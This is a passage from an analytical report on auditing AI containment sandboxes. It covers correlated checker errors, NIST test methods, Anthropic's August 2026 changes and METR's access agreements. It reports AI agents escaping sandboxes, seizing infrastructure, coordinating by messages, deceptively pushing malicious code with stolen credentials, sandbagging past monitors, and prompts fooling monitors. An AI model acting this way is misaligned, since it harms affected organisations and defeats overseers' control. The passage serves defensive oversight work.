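Software engineers have long asked whether separate people fail independently. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and choose the output by vote. This method, called *N-version programming*, relies on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

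Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested heavily. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed or if it crashed.

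Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The gap between the observed and expected counts was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

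The programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked at different universities. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both places. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of them, so it would have been useless as a check on the Virginia program.

Some of the mistakes were understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

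Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet, because some open paths are harder to spot than others. Suppose two-fifths of open paths are hard to spot and neither checker ever misses the rest. If the operator misses a quarter of the hard paths and the second checker misses half, their overall miss rates are still 10 and 20 per cent. Even if they work in isolation, both miss the same 5 per cent of all paths (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5), as they would if r were 0.25.

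Knight and Leveson drew a cautious conclusion from their experiment, which tested one small program written by students. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some of these critics of misstating what it had involved.

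*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and ran the 48 programs that passed screening on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting still helped. Across every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that at least two shared. A second check can therefore be well worth having even if its mistakes partly overlap with those of the first.

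### What makes an outsider's errors different

Nobody seems to have measured r for people who check AI containment, and measuring it would be difficult. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must be extremely reliable. Containment checks have a similar problem, since serious escapes are hopefully rare and each test environment is different.

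The premise that outsiders make different mistakes is therefore plausible but unproven, and the 1986 result gives no reason to think that having a different employer is enough to make their mistakes differ. The method and the source of information probably matter more. An outsider who relies on the operator's network diagram inherits any error in it, whereas anyone who tries to reach the internet from a test machine, including an employee, avoids those errors.

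Automated review adds another source of shared error, because operators now use AI models to read transcripts and auditors will probably do the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. An auditor who used Claude to recheck transcripts that Claude had already cleared would probably repeat some of its mistakes.

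Switching to another developer's model may help less than hoped. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same statements and used the formula above to measure how often both accepted a false one. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both were wrong fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The accuracy of each checker mattered at least as much as the difference between them, so an auditor chosen only for being different from the operator could be a poor choice.

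### Whether anyone acts on the finding

Outside findings have led to changes. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them. METR says its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report led to several revisions of both documents. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI drew on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach for its own account. Even the prospect of scrutiny can help, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

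In all these cases, though, the company chose to listen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that an early-warning threshold had already been crossed. METR could publish that disagreement but could not compel a response. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, which left readers little basis for judging METR's conclusion.

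The newest commitments leave the same gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

Customers, insurers and investors could supply some of the missing pressure for audits. Brundage told Kahn that large buyers may demand audits before relying on a model and that insurers may require them before writing a policy. That forecast seems reasonable, but the audits would help with containment only if they covered test environments, which a customer buying access to a finished model might not think to ask about.

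Delay is a fair objection to outside checks, because a finding that arrives after the run cannot stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of research speed took more than eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. The on-site investigation at OpenAI was quicker, lasting six days according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

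The cost is small compared with the budget of a leading AI company. No developer will delay every test for eleven weeks, but none has to. Trying the connections from inside a sandbox takes minutes and can be done before the run, while a long review of monitoring and staff practice can continue during the work. The shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. Kahn points out that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance skills, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away.

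One objection to external audits is security, since every party with access is another way in. The cases involving Irregular seem to support it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the site's earlier summary, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. But Irregular had built and hosted the environments, whereas an auditor can inspect a network without running agents on its own machines, often on the operator's premises. The auditor will still see material worth stealing and needs good security of its own, so the objection is a much stronger reason to limit what each auditor holds than to have no auditor.

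### The case for an internal audit team

An internal team that is separate from the builders could meet many of these objections. Ideally, it would have its own budget, report to the board, and have the authority to stop a run. Its members would not have designed the sandbox, and nobody's bonus would depend on the test going ahead. The team could even work without seeing the design documents, to make it less likely to repeat the engineers' mistakes. Since people at two universities made the same mistakes in 1986, a well-organised internal team might share fewer errors with the builders than a badly chosen outside firm would.

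An internal team would also have far better access than outside auditors. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, while OpenAI gave outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach about 1,300. An internal team can read new logs every day and check again when someone changes the configuration, without a new contract. No outside auditor detected any of the 2026 break-ins. An internal team can also act at once, as staff at Anthropic and AISI did when they halted their tests.

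That record deserves a lot of weight. The comparison isn't quite fair to auditors, because nobody had asked one to check those boundaries beforehand. Still, it suggests that an operator with little money for containment should build a capable internal team first. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this, describing audits as a complement to internal safety work, not a substitute for it.

Anthropic's staff started looking only after a competitor's disclosure, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue despite the alerts. These lapses show that giving insiders access helps little if nobody has told them to look or backed them when they want to stop. They do not prove that an audit team of the kind described above would fail, because neither group was such a team, with a standing duty to check and the power to stop a run.

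A separate team inside the company deals well with shared assumptions, and its findings may change the operator's behaviour faster than an outsider's would. It is much less effective against self-interest, because the same company employs the team, decides what it may publish and benefits from favourable findings. The people at risk also still have to trust the company. The security company that installed Mythos 5's package, for example, would have had to take Anthropic's word that an internal team had checked the sandbox and had been free to report what it found.

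## How a containment boundary is tested

Security engineers already have a procedure for checking barriers like these. SP 800-53A, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it. Federal agencies use the guide, now in its fifth revision (NIST, 2022), to find out whether the protections on their computer systems work. Most of the procedure also applies to a sandbox, because a sandbox is a computer system with a boundary.

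In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders use such a procedure on AI developers' internal sandboxes. They knew of no earlier attempt, and there had apparently been none as of September 2026. They expect some reluctance from developers, because the auditor would see sensitive details of the sandboxes and the outbound network rules.

### Examine, interview, test

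SP 800-53A gives an assessor three methods: *examine*, which means reading, inspecting or analysing something; *interview*, which means talking to the people involved; and *test*, which means operating a mechanism under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. The assessor also decides how rigorous to be and how many items to cover, on a scale of basic, focused and comprehensive. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these methods for organisations outside the federal government.

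NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes examining a document about a mechanism from examining the mechanism directly. An assessor examining a containment boundary might study the vendor's network diagram or read the settings on the vendor's machines.

Ross and Pillitteri's guide lets assessors choose their methods. For the rule that a system should deny network traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions, it suggests documents to read, people to question and mechanisms to test, but sets no minimum. An assessor could mark the rule as met after some reading and a conversation, without testing the mechanisms. That would be a mistake for a sandbox, because neither the documents nor the staff would have revealed the open connection at Irregular.

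### The claim and the ways out

Suppose a vendor runs a test environment for an AI developer, and an engineer opens an internet connection on one machine to install software and forgets to close it. Both companies say the environment has no internet access, so the auditor has to find the connection without knowing it exists.

The auditor first replaces "no internet access" with a claim precise enough to check, such as that from 1 to 14 October the agents could connect only to the model's API. The auditor then asks the developer and the vendor to agree to the same wording. Ross and Pillitteri look for a similar agreement when two systems exchange protected information, one that documents the technical interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities. Agreeing on the wording should expose any misunderstanding between the two companies, but it won't expose a connection that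 everyone has forgotten.

A good containment claim also specifies what it does not cover. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, does this well. It claims only that the agents cannot see certain files, and it explicitly does not claim network isolation. The container needs a network connection to call the model, so the agent could in principle reach outside systems even though the prompt forbids it.

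The auditor then lists every path across the boundary. For this environment the list might include:

- the model's API
- the server that supplies software packages
- automatic updates
- the service that looks up internet addresses
- the tools that send logs to the vendor's office
- the vendor's remote-support login
- the accounts of all staff who can change the settings

Paths to the operator's other systems also belong on the list. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, part of the US government's rules for cloud services, repeats NIST's requirement to monitor and control traffic at key internal connections as well as external ones. The internal connections matter here because OpenAI's agents seized parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

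Interviews help most at this stage, particularly if the auditor asks engineers about their work rather than about security. An engineer asked "Is this environment isolated?" will say yes, but being asked "How did you get the software onto these machines?" might remind the same engineer of the forgotten connection.

### Comparing the specification with the machines

The auditor then compares the claim and the list with the running configuration. The settings should come directly from the machines that will run the test, preferably while the auditor watches, rather than from a file that describes them. Network rules usually exist in several places, such as the machine's firewall, the virtual network around it and the cloud provider's account. An auditor who reads only one set of rules cannot tell what they permit in combination.

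Software can do much of this. In its work on automated assessment, NIST compares the desired state with the actual state and treats each difference as a defect. An operator can repeat an automated comparison before every run with almost no effort, but the software needs a specification precise enough to compare with the settings. It can immediately find the engineer's leftover exception if the written rule is a list of permitted destinations, but not if the rule is just the phrase "no internet access", which it can't match against the settings.

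The comparison can also miss the connection if the settings are correct but have no effect, perhaps because nobody restarted the firewall after editing its rules.

### Trying the forbidden connections

The most reliable way to find an open connection is to try connecting. The auditor runs a short program inside the sandbox that tries to contact forbidden destinations, while a computer the auditor controls outside the sandbox records anything that arrives. In the example, this test finds the open connection in seconds, provided the auditor runs the program on every machine.

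The test program should also run under the agent's own user account. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild software from its working interface, probes the boundary from that account before each run and discards the run if an isolation check fails. On the benchmark's Ubuntu machines, the network filter depends on which account makes the connection, so a test from an administrator's account could measure a different boundary from the one the agent faces.

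A test connection can fail because the destination is offline or the test program has a bug, even if the boundary would not have blocked it. DreamBench-SWE dealt with a similar problem by planting a *canary*, a harmless marked item that the agent should not be able to reach, and confirming both that the agent could not reach it and that the agent still worked. An auditor testing network access can first check that the destination answers a connection from somewhere else, and then confirm that the sandbox's permitted connection to the API still works.

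Some researchers refuse to start an experiment until the sandbox passes such tests. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) attempted forbidden file writes, new processes and network connections, and required the sandbox to deny all of them before the experiment. The researchers on these academic projects mainly wanted to stop agents from cheating on a score, but some of them checked their sandboxes more carefully than the companies testing hacking agents did.

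Established security practice includes the same idea. In one control from NIST's catalogue, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, an organisation regularly tests whether data can leave its own system. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the previous edition of SP 800-53A, warns that tests can disrupt a system in use, which is another reason to run them before the agents start.

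These attempts do not reveal unknown flaws in services the agents are allowed to contact, such as OpenAI's package server. The auditor needs a skilled attacker to look for those flaws. Charnock and colleagues suggest having capable models try to escape from the sandboxes a developer actually uses, and measuring how long any escape goes unnoticed.

### Planting harmless violations

To test the monitoring, the auditor deliberately breaks the rules in a way that cannot hurt anyone. The auditor might attempt a connection to their own computer, or plant a decoy password that opens nothing but raises an alert when an agent uses it. The auditor then records whether the monitor raised an alarm, whether it blocked the action, how long a person took to respond and what that person did. The last item matters because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the run continue.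 For the same reason, the staff on call should not know about the exercise in advance, though somebody senior should.

In the example, if nobody was watching outbound traffic, a planted connection from the machine with the open route would succeed without an alarm. The auditor would then have found two faults, the open route and the missing alarm. The missing alarm is probably more serious, because any future open connection would also go unnoticed.

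The violations should cover every kind of activity, because monitoring often has unintended gaps. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which one METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitors did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they missed subagents, which an agent launches to do part of its work. High overall coverage can also be misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic escaped its monitoring, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

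Planting only blatant violations also makes the test too easy. The METR employee found that simple prompts reliably misled the monitoring model, even after a warning about the attack. An auditor should therefore plant some violations with a plausible excuse, such as Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

### Sampling the logs

Logs can reveal a connection that has since been closed. Network logs are the best source because they record even connections an agent didn't intend to make, such as an automatic update check. The auditor should take them from a system that the agents could not alter.

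Transcripts are much less efficient for this purpose. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved break-ins. If an auditor had read 1,000 of those transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 4 per cent:

> 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.04

For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated tools after the runs had ended. It later searched all of them for public web addresses, which is a far better method than random reading.

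The logs may also be incomplete. Charnock and colleagues report that in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, about 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early. Reading the remaining logs can be expensive. The investigators' AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Before reading the logs, the auditor should count the runs and check that each one has a complete record.

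### The report and the next check

Ross and Pillitteri allow two findings for each requirement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor who could not get enough information must choose "other than satisfied". This rule is sensible for containment because it prevents a report from saying only that the auditor found no problems when the vendor refused access to its machines. The report should also name the methods behind each finding, so that readers can tell whether a boundary was tested or only described.

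The auditor, or the operator using the auditor's procedure, then has to repeat the test, because configuration drift makes every finding less reliable over time. Other industries set a timetable for retesting. Payment-card rules, for example, require a service provider that separates card data from its other networks to test the separation at least every six months and after any change to it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. Six months is too long for a test environment that staff rebuild every few weeks. A new model should also prompt a new test, even when the network stays the same, because a barrier that contained one model may not contain a more capable successor.

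### One date or a whole period

Accountants usefully distinguish between auditing the design of controls and auditing their operation. A *SOC 2* report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Cloud companies routinely send them to customers. A Type I report covers one date and gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A Type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout. It also lists the auditor's tests and their results.

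The claim about the example environment covers fourteen days, so a check on 1 October cannot support it, even if the auditor tries every connection that morning. The engineer might open the connection on the sixth and close it on the seventh. An auditor who returned on four random days would have less than a one in three chance of being there while it was open.

In a Type II approach, the auditor would instead look for evidence that the controls worked every day. The operator would run the connection test automatically before each run and keep the results where staff could not edit them. The auditor would compare those results with the list of runs, the record of configuration changes and the alerts. A run without a saved test result would count as a failure of the control, even if nothing went wrong during the run.

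Type II reports have weaknesses that would carry over to containment audits. The auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If an engineer reviews the firewall rules every week, the auditor can confirm that every review took place, but the engineer may have missed the same mistake each time. The report also always covers a past period, so by the time a report on six months of testing appears, the developer may be testing a different model.

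### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

On 31 August Anthropic announced changes that correspond to several of these steps. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it worked on the changes.

As part of the work, Anthropic searched transcripts from recent internal tests. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, which it was still fixing, but none of these led to the compromise of an outside system. Configuration faults were therefore not limited to Irregular, which strengthens the case for checking the running machines everywhere.

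Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It now has unreleased models attack the virtualisation software that separates a sandbox from the machine it runs on, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained closed pending a manual review. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

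The requirements for outside partners apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards and uses its own test software, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Besides the network limits, explicit scope and live monitoring that it asks for, partners have to do the following:

- verify the network configuration before every evaluation
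- have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real runs, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out
- carry out that exercise without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to the model to stop and report if it succeeds
- confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that face an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it

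If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

The check before every evaluation would very probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environment. But it is a first-party check, in which the partner inspects its own environment and gives Anthropic a commitment. The published list does not require anyone independent to confirm the result, or partners to plant violations to test whether the monitor works, though both requirements would be easy to add.

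The UK government's tester, AISI, made similar changes after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It could then resume most of its evaluations.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the example environment passes everything, and the auditor then runs an agent in it 300 times without an escape. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of an escape, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

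> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 300 the bound is 1 per cent.

Even if all the assumptions hold, 1 per cent is a weak guarantee for anything that runs often, because it would allow 100 escapes in 10,000 further runs. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July happened in about one run in 23,500. To rule out a rate that low, an auditor would need about 70,500 clean trials. An auditor who ran only 300 trials in that environment would normally have seen no break-ins, even though its faults led to break-ins at three companies.

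These assumptions, however, suit a valve that fails at random, regardless of earlier test results, and not an agent that looks for gaps. An agent's chance of escape depends on how hard it tries, how long it has and what it already knows. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations push models to probe their surroundings persistently and creatively. If only 30 of the 300 agents made a serious attempt, the auditor has 30 informative trials and the bound is about 10 per cent.

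The trials are not independent either. Three hundred copies of one model with the same prompt will tend to try the same things, so failures after the first few dozen may add little evidence. One copy's discovery can also change the odds for the rest. OpenAI's agents left one another messages, so once some had found a way out, the others did not have to find it themselves. The probability of escape can therefore rise from near zero to near one in a day, even if the sandbox has not changed.

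Better evidence would come from fewer, more intensive trials, each with a strong attacker who has plenty of time and full knowledge of the design. Using the model under test as the attacker, as Anthropic requires, makes the attacker as capable as the system the sandbox must hold, but only if the model does its best. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform on tests without alerting monitors designed to catch this. There is no sign that any model has held back in a containment check, but an auditor would be wise to use human experts or a different model as well.

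Even then, the auditor has no number to report. The auditor can usefully report, for example, that two experts and the model itself spent three weeks trying to get out and failed, which is more honest than giving a precise upper bound.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Instead of searching for gaps, researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that none of a certain kind exist. The best-known example is *seL4*, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that decides which other programs may use which memory and communicate with one another. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of C code behave exactly as its formal specification describes. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Later proofs showed that the kernel, when correctly configured, prevents programs from reading or changing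 data without permission.

A proof is much stronger than any number of clean trials because it covers every possible input, including those an agent might think of and the auditor might not. If the example environment ran on seL4, a proof could establish that the agent's compartment had exactly one channel, leading to the program that passes requests to the model's API, and that the agent could not create another by exploiting a bug in the kernel.

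However, the proof assumes that the processor and other hardware work as the researchers modelled them, and that certain parts outside the proof, such as the code that starts the machine, are correct. It also leaves out timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. Because it relies on the hardware model, the proof cannot rule out flaws like Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which could expose protected data on common processors through such timing effects.

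The proof would also not have covered much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a package server, an ordinary program that a kernel would have allowed them to contact. A verified kernel would have confined that server to its own permissions, but the server needed a route to the outside to do its job. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Most AI sandboxes run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof.

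A proof also cannot correct a mistake in the configuration. If the engineer in the example had added a second channel to the agent's compartment to install software and forgotten to remove it, seL4 would have enforced the configuration with that channel included. An auditor would still have to compare the configuration with the claim and test the connection.

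## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

An auditor can test whether a forbidden connection is blocked only if the operator provides an account on the right machine. If the connection is open, the auditor needs permission under the contract to tell the public. In 2026, AI companies and outside investigators negotiated access and publication rights case by case, and the terms varied widely.

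### Kinds of access

The debate about auditors' access first concerned models rather than sandboxes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more than *black-box* access, which only lets them send a model prompts and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* access adds all of them, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as documents, code and training data. Auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks and retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, while outside-the-box information helps them decide where to look for problems.

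The most useful kinds of access for auditing containment go beyond querying the model. An auditor who can only query a model can run it in their own sandbox and count how often it tries to escape. That count is evidence about the model's tendencies but not about the operator's sandbox, which the auditor cannot access.

Partial internal access might include unreleased models, models with their safeguards switched off, or the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Raw reasoning can help to show whether an agent recognised a boundary before crossing it, and whether a monitor that reads the reasoning would have noticed, but it can't show whether the firewall worked.

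With full access to weights and code, an auditor can train the model into a more determined attacker, look for bugs in the sandbox software, and examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. This access helps test whether a given sandbox can hold a given model, but neither the weights nor the source code show which settings were in force on a particular day.

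Documents, logs and staff are the best sources on what happened, such as who approved a connection, which rules applied, and what the on-call engineer did about an alert. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews in its 2025 work at Anthropic. The weakness of this approach is that a company can choose what to hand over, so the logs auditors receive may be genuine but incomplete.

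A containment auditor also needs permission to run a program inside the operator's own sandbox, which none of these categories quite covers. An auditor with the full weights of Mythos 5 but no account on Irregular's machines could have missed the open connection.

Outsiders' access has improved since 2024, at least at the largest companies, and part of the debate is now about when they test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has a commercial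 interest in this argument, since it was preparing to do such embedded work itself. But the argument is sound for containment, because testing a finished model reveals nothing about the sandboxes used for earlier ones.

### Three agreements with METR

METR made all three of the agreements below, one with OpenAI and two with Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: its four incidents | Anthropic: employee-like access |
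|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Agreed 29 July 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents, for 26 June to 13 July | The four break-ins, with transcripts from outside the period as well | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models |
| Duration | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree | Had begun by the announcement |
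| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the message-board records, nine researchers | "Wide-ranging", with staff free to share confidential information | Internal tools, company equipment and office space for six people |
| Company's control over the text | Could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Not stated with the announcement | No veto, but a right to require some redactions |
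| Published | Report of 26 August 2026 | Unclear | Results to be published by METR |

A *veto* lets the company stop a report from being published, while a *redaction right* lets it remove material from the report. The company can also limit the scope of the investigation, which can matter more than either because auditors then have no findings on the excluded questions for it to redact.

### Six days at OpenAI

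OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days to study about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then told the company what was missing. OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts in which the agent had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

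The additional visits changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although some of those agents' transcripts had gaps. Other auditors could copy this method, but only if they receive two sets of records to compare, as the investigators did with the messages and the transcripts.

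The investigators could not query the research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a serious loss because nobody from outside could re-run the model from the middle of the original transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents largely because it could do this with its models. The account of the OpenAI model's motives therefore relies heavily on what the model wrote at the time.

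The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the planned repairs. The investigation therefore produced the best outside account of how the agents behaved, but almost no independent findings about the containment boundary. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes the work as a third-party assessment "of the model behavior", though a hurried reader could easily assume the assessment covered more than that. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

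OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Their private report to the company had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others in the public version and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained. The investigators said that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

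The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls during editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed some emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Readers cannot allow for softened wording the way they can for a declared redaction.

### The complaint about OpenAI's terms

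Critics found the terms far too narrow, though some praised the investigators. The critics objected to the small team, the short period and the fixed list of questions, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Some said that a report the company could redact should not be called independent.

The investigators also disliked relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to get through so much material. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

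Wijk and colleagues answer some of these criticisms. OpenAI extended the visits when they asked for more data, raised their per-minute text-processing limit tenfold, and let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also argue that nobody could have read so much material in the time allowed without AI. That is true, but the time allowed was one of the terms the critics objected to.

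OpenAI said it chose its dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack but poor for a study of containment, because they leave out the escape in May and the later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The end date also weakened the evidence from within the permitted period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran it, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not check, because they had no transcripts from those days. The critics are therefore right about scope, and the extra visits do not resolve their objection.

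### Anthropic's broader terms

Anthropic announced more generous access for the investigation of its own incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, which should let it test Anthropic's claim that there were no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but any extension needs both parties' agreement.

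It is unclear whether METR has published its report on these incidents. An eight-week term that began in September would have ended by late November unless the parties extended it. METR published other work on Anthropic in October and November, about the company's August risk report and the speed of its research, but that work is separate from the incident report.

The October arrangement goes further because it isn't tied to a single event. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the arrangement aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access,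 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, though EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Giving up the veto is a real concession by Anthropic. Older terms still governed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was published five days later. Under those terms, Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither.

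A broad redaction right can still do much of a veto's work. METR freely stated its main conclusions in its November assessment of research speed, but much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see it have to accept METR's interpretation or reject it without knowing the alternatives. (The assessment appeared only three weeks after the October announcement, so it may be an imperfect guide to how the new terms will work.)

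### Why developers want limits

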